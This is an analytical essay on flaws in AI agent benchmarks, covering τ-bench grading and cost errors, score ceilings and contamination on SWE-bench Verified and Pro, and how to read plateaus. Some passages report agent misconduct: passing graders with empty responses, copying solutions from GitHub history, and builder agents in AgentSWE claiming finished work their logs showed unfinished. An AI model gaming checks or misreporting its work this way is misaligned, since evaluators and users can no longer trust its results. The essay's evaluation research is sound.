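Tool-Calling follows this pattern, but the Generalist works through the task on its own, sends the customer one closing message and exits. Unless the Generalist had transferred the customer, the simulated customer usually did not send the stop signal, so the grader never compared the databases. HAL scored these attempts zero, the same as a real failure. The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's attempts but only 51% of the Generalist's. The ungraded attempts had not run out of steps, since half of them ended within nine actions.

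Liu used a separate fault in the records to work out which attempts the grader had reached. τ-bench's grader finds the correct end state by replaying the reference solution in the same environment the agent used, and the environment adds those actions to the agent's own list. Liu compared each list with the agent's tool calls in the raw logs and treated the leftover actions as the grader's. These leftover actions appeared in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, yet its list held the full reference solution.

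Liu then replayed the agents' own actions for the ungraded attempts and applied τ-bench's grading rule, without running any agent again. The Generalist's overall score on the 41 tasks rose from 30% to 43%, and Tool-Calling's hardly moved:

| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all attempts graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
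| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |

The 13-point gap became a tie. The Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, but by three points or less for five of those seven. Each Generalist figure is based on 40 to 82 attempts, so differences that small are not meaningful. The two scaffolds swapped places only for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

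The fault also changed the order of models within the Generalist, because some models ended conversations without a transfer more often than others, or had more correct work among their ungraded attempts. Grading every attempt raised DeepSeek V3's score by 20 points and GPT-4.1's by seven, which moved DeepSeek V3 from three points behind GPT-4.1 to ten points ahead. Across the 27 saved runs in the two scaffolds, it reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs.

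The two scaffolds' corrected scores are about equal under the same rule, but this does not mean the Generalist completes 43% of the tasks. Most of its gain came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database. τ-bench passes an attempt at such a task whenever the database ends up unchanged, which is also how Zhu and colleagues' agent passed with empty responses. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or instructions of 24 of the 50 tasks.

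The evidence is stronger for tasks that require a change to the database, because an agent cannot pass those by doing nothing. On these tasks, the Generalist's score rose from 28% to 33%, and in all 23 newly passing attempts the agent had made the required change itself. Liu's replay may slightly understate the Generalist's score. On attempts that the original grader had graded, the replay gave the same result 84% of the time, and in nearly every disagreement the original grader had passed the attempt and the replay had failed it.

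On SWE-bench Verified, agents next to each other in the corrected ranking were too close to rank reliably, though more tasks might eventually separate them. The fault at HAL depended on how a scaffold ends a conversation with a customer, so it would have lowered the Generalist's score by a similar amount on 50 airline tasks or 5,000.

Liu also found an uneven error in HAL's reported costs. HAL's logging software could record one model call twice, once for the call itself and once for the program that wrapped it, and HAL added both to the cost. The reported cost was exactly double the true one in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. For example, HAL lists $149.98 for a run of Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort in Tool-Calling that cost $74.99. Because only some costs doubled, the error changes agents' positions relative to each other on HAL's charts of accuracy against cost.

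Liu reported the three errors in September 2026. Five weeks later, HAL's maintainers replied that they had reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard. The airline page now marks the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's, but the published scores have not changed.

### Re-grading τ²-bench with newer graders

A correct repair to a grader can also reorder agents. τ²-bench lets users re-grade saved attempts with its newest grading code, and Liu did this for three sets of tasks.

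The maintainers had announced that release 1.0.1 would change scores in banking, a newer addition to the benchmark. No pass became a failure, but some agents gained more passes than others. This reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among 17 entries (3%), so the ranking as a whole was stable, though Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

Release 1.0.0 changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. The list of changes included the fixes but no warning that old and new scores were no longer comparable. When Liu re-graded four older sets of attempts, 77 of the 800 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. One model lost seven points and another gained 2.5. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

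The telecom re-grade failed because of a mismatched name. In one version of these tasks, the agent works alone and operates the customer's phone as well as its own tools. The re-grading program identifies these runs by the agent's name, but four of the saved files used a slightly different name. For those files, the program rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools, so every replayed action on the phone failed. It printed warnings but still reported scores, which were 59 to 82 points lower than the originals. One fell from 99% to 17%. A similar file with the expected name kept its original score, which confirms the cause.

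Most people would be suspicious of a drop that large, but not of the airline changes, which are a few points in either direction and look like ordinary variation between runs.

### Reading a leaderboard

On a leaderboard such as SWE-bench Verified, a reader can treat the top ten as a single group and choose among them on cost, speed or results on their own work. Publishers who report tiers should say which statistical rule they used and whether they corrected for multiple comparisons, because the choice of rule can more than double the size of the top tier.

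A claim that better tests or cleaner tasks have "reshuffled" a leaderboard needs a baseline. Anyone with per-task results can get one by removing the same number of tasks, or the same share of passes, at random a few thousand times and counting how many pairs of agents swap places each time. If the real correction swaps a similar number, the new order is no more trustworthy than the old one. Movement between tiers is better evidence of a real change, especially if it exceeds what random removal produces.

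The baseline would not have uncovered HAL's fault, because the published scores don't show that the grader skipped half of one scaffold's attempts. Liu recommends printing the share of attempts graded beside every score. A row that read "30%, with 51% of attempts graded" would have shown readers the problem.

Each score should also be reported with the versions of the grader and tasks that produced it. τ²-bench now keeps results from its 1.x and 2.0 releases on separate pages, with a warning that they are not comparable. When maintainers re-grade old attempts instead, Liu suggests that they publish the changed verdicts for each task. Liu also suggests that the re-grading program stop if too many replayed actions return different results than in the original run. That check would have caught the telecom failure before it produced a score.

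## Estimating the highest score a flawed benchmark allows

If a fraction a of a benchmark's tasks is unpassable, the score ceiling is 1 − a, the score of a perfect agent that neither guesses nor remembers what the graders require. The ceiling estimate is therefore only as accurate as the estimate of a. To estimate a, some auditors have checked only the tasks that a strong model fails. Others have screened every task and reviewed the suspicious ones, or had a program count the faults and then corrected the count for the program's mistakes.

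### Checking only the tasks a strong model fails

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%):

- 49 tasks (35.5%) had narrow tests, which insist on one way of writing the solution and reject other correct ones.
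- 26 tasks (18.8%) had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the instruction doesn't mention.
- 7 tasks (5.1%) had other faults.

Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, which puts the ceiling at 83.6%.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 struggled with, where faults are bound to be concentrated, so it doesn't show that most of the benchmark is faulty. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks rejected correct work, a perfect agent would score about 41%, but the best published score at the time of the audit was already 80.9%.

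The tests for pylint-4551 are narrow because they import a function that the issue never names, while the tests for sympy-18199 are wide. The sympy-18199 issue is about `nthroot_mod`, a function in the mathematics library SymPy that finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. The reported bug is that the function misses the answer zero when the given remainder is a multiple of p. An agent can fix that with one extra check.

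However, the tests also cover the pull request's two other issues and its extension of the function to values of p that are not prime. OpenAI found that models often made the described fix correctly but failed the tests for the rest. A maintainer could repair the task by adding the two missing issues to the instruction. OpenAI now classifies this kind of fault as an underspecified prompt instead of wide tests.

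Auditing only an agent's failures misses most tests that check too little, but this doesn't affect the ceiling because a perfect agent would pass those tasks anyway. But the ceiling estimate will be too high if o3 passed some unfair tasks by guessing or remembering the answer. If 5% of the 362 unaudited tasks were unfair in this way, there would be 18 more faulty tasks and the ceiling would be 80%.

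Aggarwal's audit suggests few such tasks exist. Its two language models flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top 30 entries had solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the entries had solved. The models wrongly flag about 4% of sound tasks, so most of that 5% may be false alarms.

### Screening every task first

For SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI instead ran an automated filter over the instruction, tests and models' attempts for each of the 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which then went through two separate reviews.

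In the agent-assisted review, Codex-based agents worked inside each task's repository, where they could run tests and examine failed attempts. After several independent passes, a researcher read the agents' summaries and decided whether the task was broken. The review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the human review, five software engineers assessed each flagged task. They formed a first opinion from the instruction, the tests and the gold patch before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

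OpenAI describes a task from a program that converts tables of contents to Markdown. The instruction specifies the exact spacing and gives examples that begin with one space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instruction fails.

The two reviews probably differ partly because the agents were told to look in nearby code for details missing from the instruction before calling a task underspecified. The engineers were also more likely to report several faults in one task. The largest disagreement was over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

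The agents' count may also be low because of a bias in the models. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* (2026) found that when GPT-5.4 could run a benchmark's grading program, it tended to blame its own code for failures the benchmark had caused. OpenAI's agents could also run tests, so they may have made the same mistake, although the researcher's final check may have caught some of these cases.

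The engineers and the agents disagree less about the ceiling than about how many tasks are broken. Tests that check too little make a task broken but don't lower the ceiling, because they don't reject correct work. The engineers named this as the main fault in about 69 tasks and the agents in about 30. Leaving those tasks out reduces the engineers' count from 249 to about 180 and the agents' from 200 to about 170. The estimated ceiling then rises from 66% to about 75% on the engineers' count and from 73% to about 77% on the agents'. These figures assume that the tasks left out have no other fault that rejects correct work, which is doubtful for the engineers' count because they often found more than one fault in a task.

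Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both counts leave out any faults it missed. If 5% of those tasks reject correct work, the ceiling would be another three points lower. Reviewing even a random 50 of the 445 would have given an estimate of how many faulty tasks the filter missed.

### Correcting an automated auditor's count

An automated auditor flags some sound tasks and misses some broken ones. Its precision is the share of flagged tasks that really are broken, and its recall is the share of broken tasks that it flags. Multiplying the flagged share of the benchmark by the precision gives the share that is both flagged and broken. Dividing by the recall then adds the broken tasks that the auditor missed:

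true share = flagged share × precision / recall

Using only the task files, Wang and colleagues' auditor found major faults in 21 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of its major findings in this mode, and the auditor had caught 67% of the known faults in Terminal-Bench 2. The formula gives 21 × 0.73 / 0.67, or about 23 tasks with major faults. But the auditor achieved that 67% recall when it could also read agents' attempts, and without them it finds only about half as many of the same major faults. Lowering the recall to about 35% gives roughly 43 tasks, or 9% of the benchmark, and a ceiling of 91%.

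The 67% recall figure is the weak part of this calculation. It comes from a different benchmark with a short list of known faults, so the true recall could plausibly be between 45% and 83%. With the same adjustment, that range would give 35 to 64 broken tasks and a ceiling between 87% and 93%.

On SWE-bench Pro, the auditor found major faults in 85 of the 731 tasks, again using only the task files. The formula gives 93 broken tasks if recall is 67%, and roughly 175, or 24% of the benchmark, if it is 35%. The second estimate is close to OpenAI's figures of 170 and 180, but this is partly luck, since a modest change in recall would move the estimate by dozens of tasks.

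Precision and recall also have to use the same definition of a correct flag. *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* tested auditors on faults that benchmark makers had already acknowledged and fixed. Counting any flag on a faulty task as correct, even if the auditor didn't identify the actual fault, overstated recall by up to 54 points. When it had to identify the actual fault, GPT-5.4 in Codex had a recall of 35% to 60%.

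Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 500 tasks are broken. An auditor flags 80 of them, but names the real fault in only 40, and it also flags 40 sound tasks:

| Standard for a correct flag | Precision | Recall | Estimated broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task is broken | 67% | 80% | 100 |
| The auditor named the real fault | 33% | 40% | 100 |
| Loose standard for precision, strict for recall | 67% | 40% | 200 |

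Either standard gives the right answer, but mixing them doubles it.

Another drawback of precision is that it depends on how common broken tasks are. Suppose an auditor flags 89% of broken tasks and 4% of sound ones. On a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with 50 broken, it flags about 45 broken tasks and 38 sound ones, so its precision is 54%. If 300 of the tasks are broken, it flags 267 broken tasks and 28 sound ones, and its precision is 91%. A precision measured on one benchmark can therefore be badly wrong for another.

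The rate at which an auditor flags sound tasks is a better figure to carry over, because it doesn't depend on how many tasks are broken. If r is the recall, u is the share of sound tasks flagged and F is the flagged share of the whole benchmark, then:

true share = (F − u) / (r − u)

Rogan and Gladen worked out the same correction for medical tests. Aggarwal measured both rates on tasks whose quality was known from human audits and agents' results. The two language models together flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified, and the corrected share is also 23% because the false alarms and misses almost cancel out.

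The result for SWE-bench Pro is less certain. The models flagged 35% of its tasks, but they caught only 78% of its known faulty tasks, and nobody has measured how often they flag its sound ones. If they flag 4% of sound tasks, as on SWE-bench Verified, the corrected share of faulty tasks is 42%. If they flag 15%, it is 32%.

Subtracting Aggarwal's shares from 100% doesn't give a ceiling, because the models flagged a task if any reasonable fix would fail, even if most would pass. For example, django-16667 asks that a date-entry form not crash when a user submits an enormous year. The test requires the form to return the exact text `0-0-0`, but a fix that returned the submitted values unchanged would also stop the crash. An agent can still pass by making the same choice as the original developer.

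The models gave their worst grade to tasks whose tests depend on how the fix was written, for example on a private function or a name that the instruction never mentions. There were 39 such tasks in SWE-bench Verified (8%) and 115 in SWE-bench Pro (16%). These tasks are the most likely to be impossible to pass. If none of them can be passed, the highest possible scores are about 92% and 84%.

### Other audits of SWE-bench Pro

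Others have audited SWE-bench Pro with different methods. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes its author's audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, which used Claude to examine them. The most common problem was tests that barely check the requested feature, which doesn't lower the ceiling. But one task from the software project flipt does lower it, because a correct solution fails the tests. The original developers had written an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of", so their tests require the answer "false" for whether 3 is absent from a list that doesn't contain it. A commenter on the post who audited the whole benchmark judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

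The company Datacurve examined agents' attempts at tasks rather than the task instructions. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it took 30 random tasks, ran ten model configurations three times on each and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. A perfect agent whose patches were rejected at the same rate would score 76%. With only 30 tasks, that estimate could be off by about 15 points either way. Datacurve also makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, whose tests rejected 1.1% of correct patches and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones in the same comparison.

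Dan and colleagues at Scale AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), but the ceiling could have been higher than 34%. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific change was to grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of a project's whole test suite. Running the whole suite could exhaust the memory or time limit, but it didn't always make a task impossible. The faults that most clearly cause correct work to be rejected are requirements that the instruction omits (141 tasks) or contradicts (15), which together affect 21% of the benchmark.

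| Audit of SWE-bench Pro | Faults counted | Share of tasks | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, engineers | All serious faults | 34% | 66% |
| OpenAI, agents and researcher | All serious faults | 27% | 73% |
| OpenAI, engineers | Without tests that check too little | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI, agents and researcher | Without tests that check too little | 23% | 77% |
| Datacurve | Correct patches rejected | 24% of correct patches | 76% |
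| Commenter on LessWrong | Unsolvable tasks | 15–24% | 76–85% |
| Wang and colleagues, corrected | Major faults | 13–24% | 76–87% |
| Dan and colleagues | Omitted or contradicted requirements | 21% | 79% |
| Aggarwal | Worst grade for strict tests | 16% | 84% |

Audits that count only faults likely to cause correct work to be rejected mostly imply a ceiling between 75% and 85%. The often-quoted figure of 30% broken tasks implies a ceiling of 70%, which is probably too low because the 30% includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

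A vague instruction lowers the ceiling only if the grader accepts only one reading of it. *TestJack* (2026) reports that an audit of DeepSWE, whose instructions were written from scratch instead of taken from GitHub issues, found underspecified instructions in 29 of the 113 tasks. One of these instructions, for a scrolling text display, leaves the display's starting state unclear when automatic scrolling is off. The official tests check the starting state only with scrolling on, where both readings give the same result, so neither reading fails. Subtracting all 29 tasks would put DeepSWE's ceiling at 74%, but Datacurve's low rate of wrongly rejected patches suggests that the ceiling is far higher.

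Repairing tasks allows a more direct check on the highest possible score than estimating the share of broken ones. Each of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired version was passed by at least one of the systems they ran. This is strong evidence that the tasks are passable, though a model could have reproduced a solution from its training data.

### Scores above the ceiling

Agents have already scored above these estimates. When OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Pro, the best score was 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound. Even if the top agent passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 75 of the 219 broken tasks, about a third. That minimum share is 28% using the auditing agents' count of broken tasks and 42% using the engineers' count. The real share is probably higher, since no agent is likely to pass every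 sound task.

Scores have also passed the estimated ceiling on SWE-bench Verified. The best score in February 2026, 80.9%, was just under the ceiling of 83.6%. Digital Applied (2026), which summarises Anthropic's published results, lists 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95% for Claude Fable 5 in June. Fable 5's score is an average over five trials, so a lucky run doesn't explain it. To reach 95%, an agent must pass at least 57 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found faulty.

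A ceiling like this is therefore soft. If an agent gets past the hidden requirements of a share h of the faulty tasks, the highest score it can reach is:

1 − a(1 − h)

Reviewers considered 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified unfair, so an agent that scores above 83.6% must be passing some of those tasks. To reach its score, Fable 5 must pass at least 70% of them. On SWE-bench Pro, where 30% of tasks are considered unfair, the best score requires passing at least 34% of them.

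Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little. In a flipt task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the agent has to add a cache, a store of recent results that saves the program from fetching them again. The tests cover only error cases, so a cache that never stores or finds anything passes. Tests like this explain part of the excess on SWE-bench Pro. Even if every task whose main fault is weak tests counts as passable, though, an agent that scores 80.3% must still have passed at least 26 of the agents' remaining 170 broken tasks, or 36 of the engineers' 180.

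An agent may guess a requirement that the task doesn't state, because the original developers often made the obvious choice. On average, the top 30 entries on SWE-bench Verified passed 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal's models had flagged, compared with 88% of the others. The models flagged four of the known sound tasks because the tests require details such as an exact error message or a fixed order for a list. Nearly all the top entries had passed these four tasks, which suggests that agents tend to choose the same details as the developers.

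The reviewers may also have judged some tasks too harshly. OpenAI describes the 82 tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a better model might be able to work out from the surrounding code what the tests require.

An agent that finds the original code also finds every name and value the tests require. Dan and colleagues report that one frontier model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. When they blocked GitHub, only 237 of those tasks still passed. The other 114 add almost 16 points to a score on the 731 tasks, enough to lift an agent from below the ceiling to above it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings in June 2026 after finding that some models had copied solutions from a project's commit history.

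Evaluators can prevent this by limiting what the agent can reach. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that comes after the issue. These measures don't help if the solution is already in the model's memory.

### Evidence that models remember the answers

Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data, is hard to avoid for SWE-bench Verified because its tasks come from popular public projects. OpenAI first noticed it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible, including the Django task for which the model recalled a parameter that the instruction never requested. If all 31 are among the 82 faulty tasks, an agent with the same knowledge could score up to 89.8% without solving any of the other 51.

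OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 saw the description, gold patch and tests, and had 15 turns to question the model and draw out details it could know only from training. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the answer revealed. Another judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people then reviewed them.

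Each model reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2, given part of one sentence from a Django issue about missing usernames, produced the exact condition from the gold patch. The condition also covers missing passwords, which the hint didn't mention.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code in an Astropy task word for word and named the file and function that contained it.
- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, reproduced details of its description and the new pattern that the gold patch uses to check usernames.

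This is convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how much their scores depend on memory, because a model may remember a task that it could have solved unaided. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a whole gold patch. Memory is therefore less likely to explain the high scores on that benchmark than weak tests, guessing and copying are.

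Anthropic has published evidence that memory doesn't explain its models' progress on SWE-bench. According to an outside summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude-based auditor estimates the probability that each patch came from memory. It looks for code and distinctive comments that match the original, and it disregards similarities that any competent programmer would produce. The model's gains remained however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspicious patches, according to *Section 6* of the summary.

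That result counts against the idea that newer models score higher mainly by reproducing memorized solutions. It is weaker evidence about the faulty tasks, where a model may need to remember only one name or error message. A patch that contains a remembered parameter name but otherwise original code would look much like one written without memorized details.

Aggarwal proposes a way to tell whether a model remembers a task's solution or infers it. Researchers would ask models for the details that a faulty task's tests require, first with only the issue and then with the project's code as well. A model that can supply them only with the code has probably worked them out from the project's conventions. A model that produces an arbitrary name from the issue alone has more likely seen the solution, especially if models trained before the solution was public cannot do the same.

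## Telling an exhausted benchmark from a limit of the agents

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. A plateau like this has four possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once:

| Explanation | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
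| The remaining tasks are broken | Correct attempts fail, different agents fail for the same reason, and skilled people fail too |
| The agents have reached a limit | The tasks are sound, people can do them, and the agents' work contains real mistakes |
| The score has too little resolution | A finer measure of the same attempts separates agents that the score ties |
| Different agents fail on different tasks | The agents together solve far more tasks than the best one does alone |

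You can't tell these explanations apart from a leaderboard alone. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score it allows. If the models are tied at a lower level, they call the benchmark stagnated. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the uncertainty in that gap. A value near 1 means the top models are tied. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they studied are saturated.

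However, the index uses the best observed score as the ceiling. On SWE-bench Verified, scores of 79.2% for first place and 76.8% for fifth give an index of 0.96. A benchmark of the same size whose top five agents scored between 16.8% and 19.2% would also get 0.96, although those agents would be failing about four in five tasks. Other checks are therefore needed to tell whether the benchmark is exhausted or the agents have reached their limit.

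### Reading the remaining failures

Reviewers can read the failed attempts and judge whether the agent or the task caused the failure. When OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks that o3 struggled with.

A task is probably broken if different agents fail it for the same reason, whatever code they wrote. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) describes three such tasks in SWE-bench. In astropy-7606, all eight agents passed every test, but the benchmark recorded them as failures. In astropy-8707 and astropy-8872, the grading software failed while it was setting up or collecting the tests, so it couldn't grade any patch fairly. The maintainers confirmed all three bugs. A shared failure is weaker evidence of a broken task when it depends on the code, because similar models can make the same mistake.

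Reading the records of agents' work can also show that the agents are at fault. *AgentSWE* (2026) asks coding agents to build other agents to a customer's requirements, then tests the results on cases the builders haven't seen. The best average score was 19.1 for creating an agent and 31.6 for editing one. The records showed that builders tailored their work to the visible examples, delivered programs that looked complete but didn't work, and claimed to have finished work that their logs showed was unfinished. AI agents labelled these failures, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

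An agent that fails a flawed task might also have failed a corrected version. For example, it could choose the wrong name for a function that the tests import and also write the function badly. The share of failures that occur on flawed tasks is therefore an upper limit on how much of a plateau the flaws explain. In Terminal-Bench 2, fixing 31% of the tasks added only about five points to a strong agent's score.

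### Counting the tasks that no agent has solved

If one agent passes a task, the task is passable in some way. Liu and colleagues counted how many SWE-bench Verified tasks the leading entries had solved between them:

| Entries counted | All of them solved | At least one solved | None solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 378 | 414 (82.8%) | 86 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 440 (88.0%) | 60 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 449 (89.8%) | 51 |
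| Top 20 | 250 | 459 (91.8%) | 41 |
| Top 50 | 146 | 465 (93.0%) | 35 |

Dong and colleagues put the share of tasks solved by at least one of the top ten entries at 91%, using the leaderboard of September 2026. That is at least ten points more than the best single entry solves, so even the best entry still fails some tasks that can be passed.

Most of the agents' successes overlap, although this looks like support for the idea that different agents fail on different tasks. For each pair of agents, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of the weaker agent's solved tasks that the stronger one had also solved. Among the leading agents the median was 93.5%, compared with 77.4% if each agent's successes had fallen on tasks at random. The top two entries each solved 396 tasks and had 378 in common. Always choosing the right one of the two for each task would add only 18 tasks, or 3.6 points,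 to either agent's score.

The combined total also overstates what a single sound agent could achieve. Each added agent brings another chance of a lucky guess, a remembered solution or a wrong patch that weak tests accept. OpenAI's reviewers found 82 faulty tasks among the 500, so at most 418 are sound. At least 31 of the 449 tasks that the top ten agents together solved must therefore be faulty.

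The 51 tasks that none of the top ten agents solved could be broken or hard. Liu and colleagues compared them with human reviewers' 2024 estimates of how long each task would take a developer. The reviewers expected 49% of the tasks that all ten agents solved to take less than 15 minutes, but only 14% of the tasks that none solved. They expected a third of the unsolved tasks to take more than an hour. Liu and colleagues conclude that the unsolved tasks are not simply defective.

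That is good evidence that difficulty matters, but the tasks may still be flawed. Aggarwal's two language models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 entries had solved, and a task can be both long and unfairly graded. The seven or so unsolved tasks that reviewers thought would take less than 15 minutes are the most suspicious, since difficulty is a poor explanation for why no entry solved them.

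### Running the same agent again

Repeated attempts separate tasks that an agent cannot do from tasks that it does unreliably. If an agent has a probability p of passing a task, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

OpenAI gave o3 64 attempts at each task. An agent that passes a task 5% of the time has a 96% chance of passing at least once in 64 attempts, so if it fails all of them, its true pass rate is probably below 5%. But the task could be impossible to pass, or it could be sound but far beyond the agent's ability, so someone still has to read it. OpenAI audited every task that o3 had not solved consistently, including those it sometimes passed. The tasks it sometimes passed could be hard but fair, or they could have a hidden requirement that o3 sometimes guessed.

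Repeated submissions also show how much of a small rise may be noise. Teams had submitted five combinations of scaffold and model to SWE-bench Verified more than once. Liu and colleagues found that the scores for each combination differed by between 13 and 116 tasks, with a median of 27, or 5.4 points. Some of this variation probably comes from changes teams made to their scaffolds between submissions. Still, the six-point rise that OpenAI called a slowdown is only slightly larger than that median.

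### Trying fresh tasks of the same kind

If broken tasks are holding a score down, new agents should keep improving on other tasks of the same kind, whereas agents that have reached a general limit should stall on those tasks too. The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months that overlapped the SWE-bench Verified plateau. This counts strongly against a general limit on coding ability, though a score that starts at 23% also has more room to rise.

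Comparing how fast two scores improve is more informative than comparing their levels. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) tested agents on newer GitHub issues. The best agent solved 19.25%, at a time when leading agents had reported scores above 60% on SWE-bench Verified. Developers tuning their agents to SWE-bench could have contributed to this gap, so the researchers scored tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses separately from tasks from other projects. The best agent solved 22.96% of the first group and 18.89% of the second, even though the second group's projects were generally simpler. Familiarity with the projects may therefore help, but a difference of about four points is a small part of a gap of more than 40. Harder tasks, faults in the new tasks or memory of particular SWE-bench solutions could account for the rest.

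Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks from private company code that models could not have found online. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had the best score, 38.8%, while Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents evidently still have a lot of room to improve at software engineering. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and Specific Labs did not match their difficulty to SWE-bench's, so the gap doesn't measure how much of the SWE-bench score comes from memory.

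### Asking people to do the tasks

If someone completes a task without inside information, the task is passable and its instructions are sufficient. The original developer's solution doesn't show this, because that developer usually wrote the tests too.

The most thorough study of this kind is ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, recruited 458 members of the public for 90-minute sessions and allowed each person one attempt per game. Every game was beaten by at least two people. Success rates on the public games ranged from 2 out of 14 players to 10 out of 10.

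The perfect record is partly a result of selection, because ARC Prize revised or dropped games that proved too difficult. This is useful because it makes an unpassable game unlikely. Human failures are harder to interpret. The 12 people who did not finish the hardest public game may have needed more time, and someone who fails a coding task may just not know the project.

In software engineering, this check also takes hours of expert work for many tasks. Dan and colleagues used a version of it when they repaired SWE-bench Pro. They had a second engineer pass the tests using only the repaired instruction. Reviewers like OpenAI's can cover more tasks, but when they judge a task nearly impossible, they are predicting what a skilled person could do.

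### When pass/fail marking causes the plateau

A score can also stop rising because of how the benchmark marks each attempt. Dong and colleagues showed this by marking the same attempts in different ways.

ALE-Bench has 40 programming contests with no perfect answer, only better and worse ones, such as a shorter delivery route. Its official score measures how well an agent would have placed against human contestants. By that score, the top ten of the benchmark's 145 models form three tiers. Dong and colleagues then counted each attempt as a pass if it matched or beat the median human. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became a single tier.

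Pass/fail marking hid differences that still existed between the models. Nearly half of all attempts (47.8%) beat the median human, and all of these received the same credit, however large the margin. Partial credit for attempts below the median did not separate the leading models, because they rarely fell below it. The top ten separated into three tiers again only when the score also rewarded work above the median. With 40 contests, the exact number of tiers is uncertain, but there were at least two in 99.6% of random resamples.

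Their graded score places each attempt between a weak baseline and a strong reference:

s = log(J/J_base) / log(J_ref/J_base)

J is the quantity the task measures, such as a contest score or a speedup. An attempt scores 0 if it matches the baseline and 1 if it matches the reference. Dong and colleagues raise negative scores to 0 and cap scores at 3 so that no single task can dominate the average. An attempt that breaks the task's basic rules also scores 0.

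### Why a higher bar moves the problem

The obvious remedy for a test that everyone passes is a higher pass mark. Suppose that on one contest the baseline score is 100, the median human scores 200 and the winner scores 500. Three agents score 150, 300 and 600:

| Agent's result | Pass mark at 200 | Pass mark at 500 | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Fail | Fail | 0.6 |
| 300 | Pass | Fail | 1.6 |
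| 600 | Pass | Pass | 2.6 |

The two stronger agents tie at the lower pass mark and the two weaker ones tie at the higher mark, because a single pass mark separates only agents that fall on opposite sides of it.

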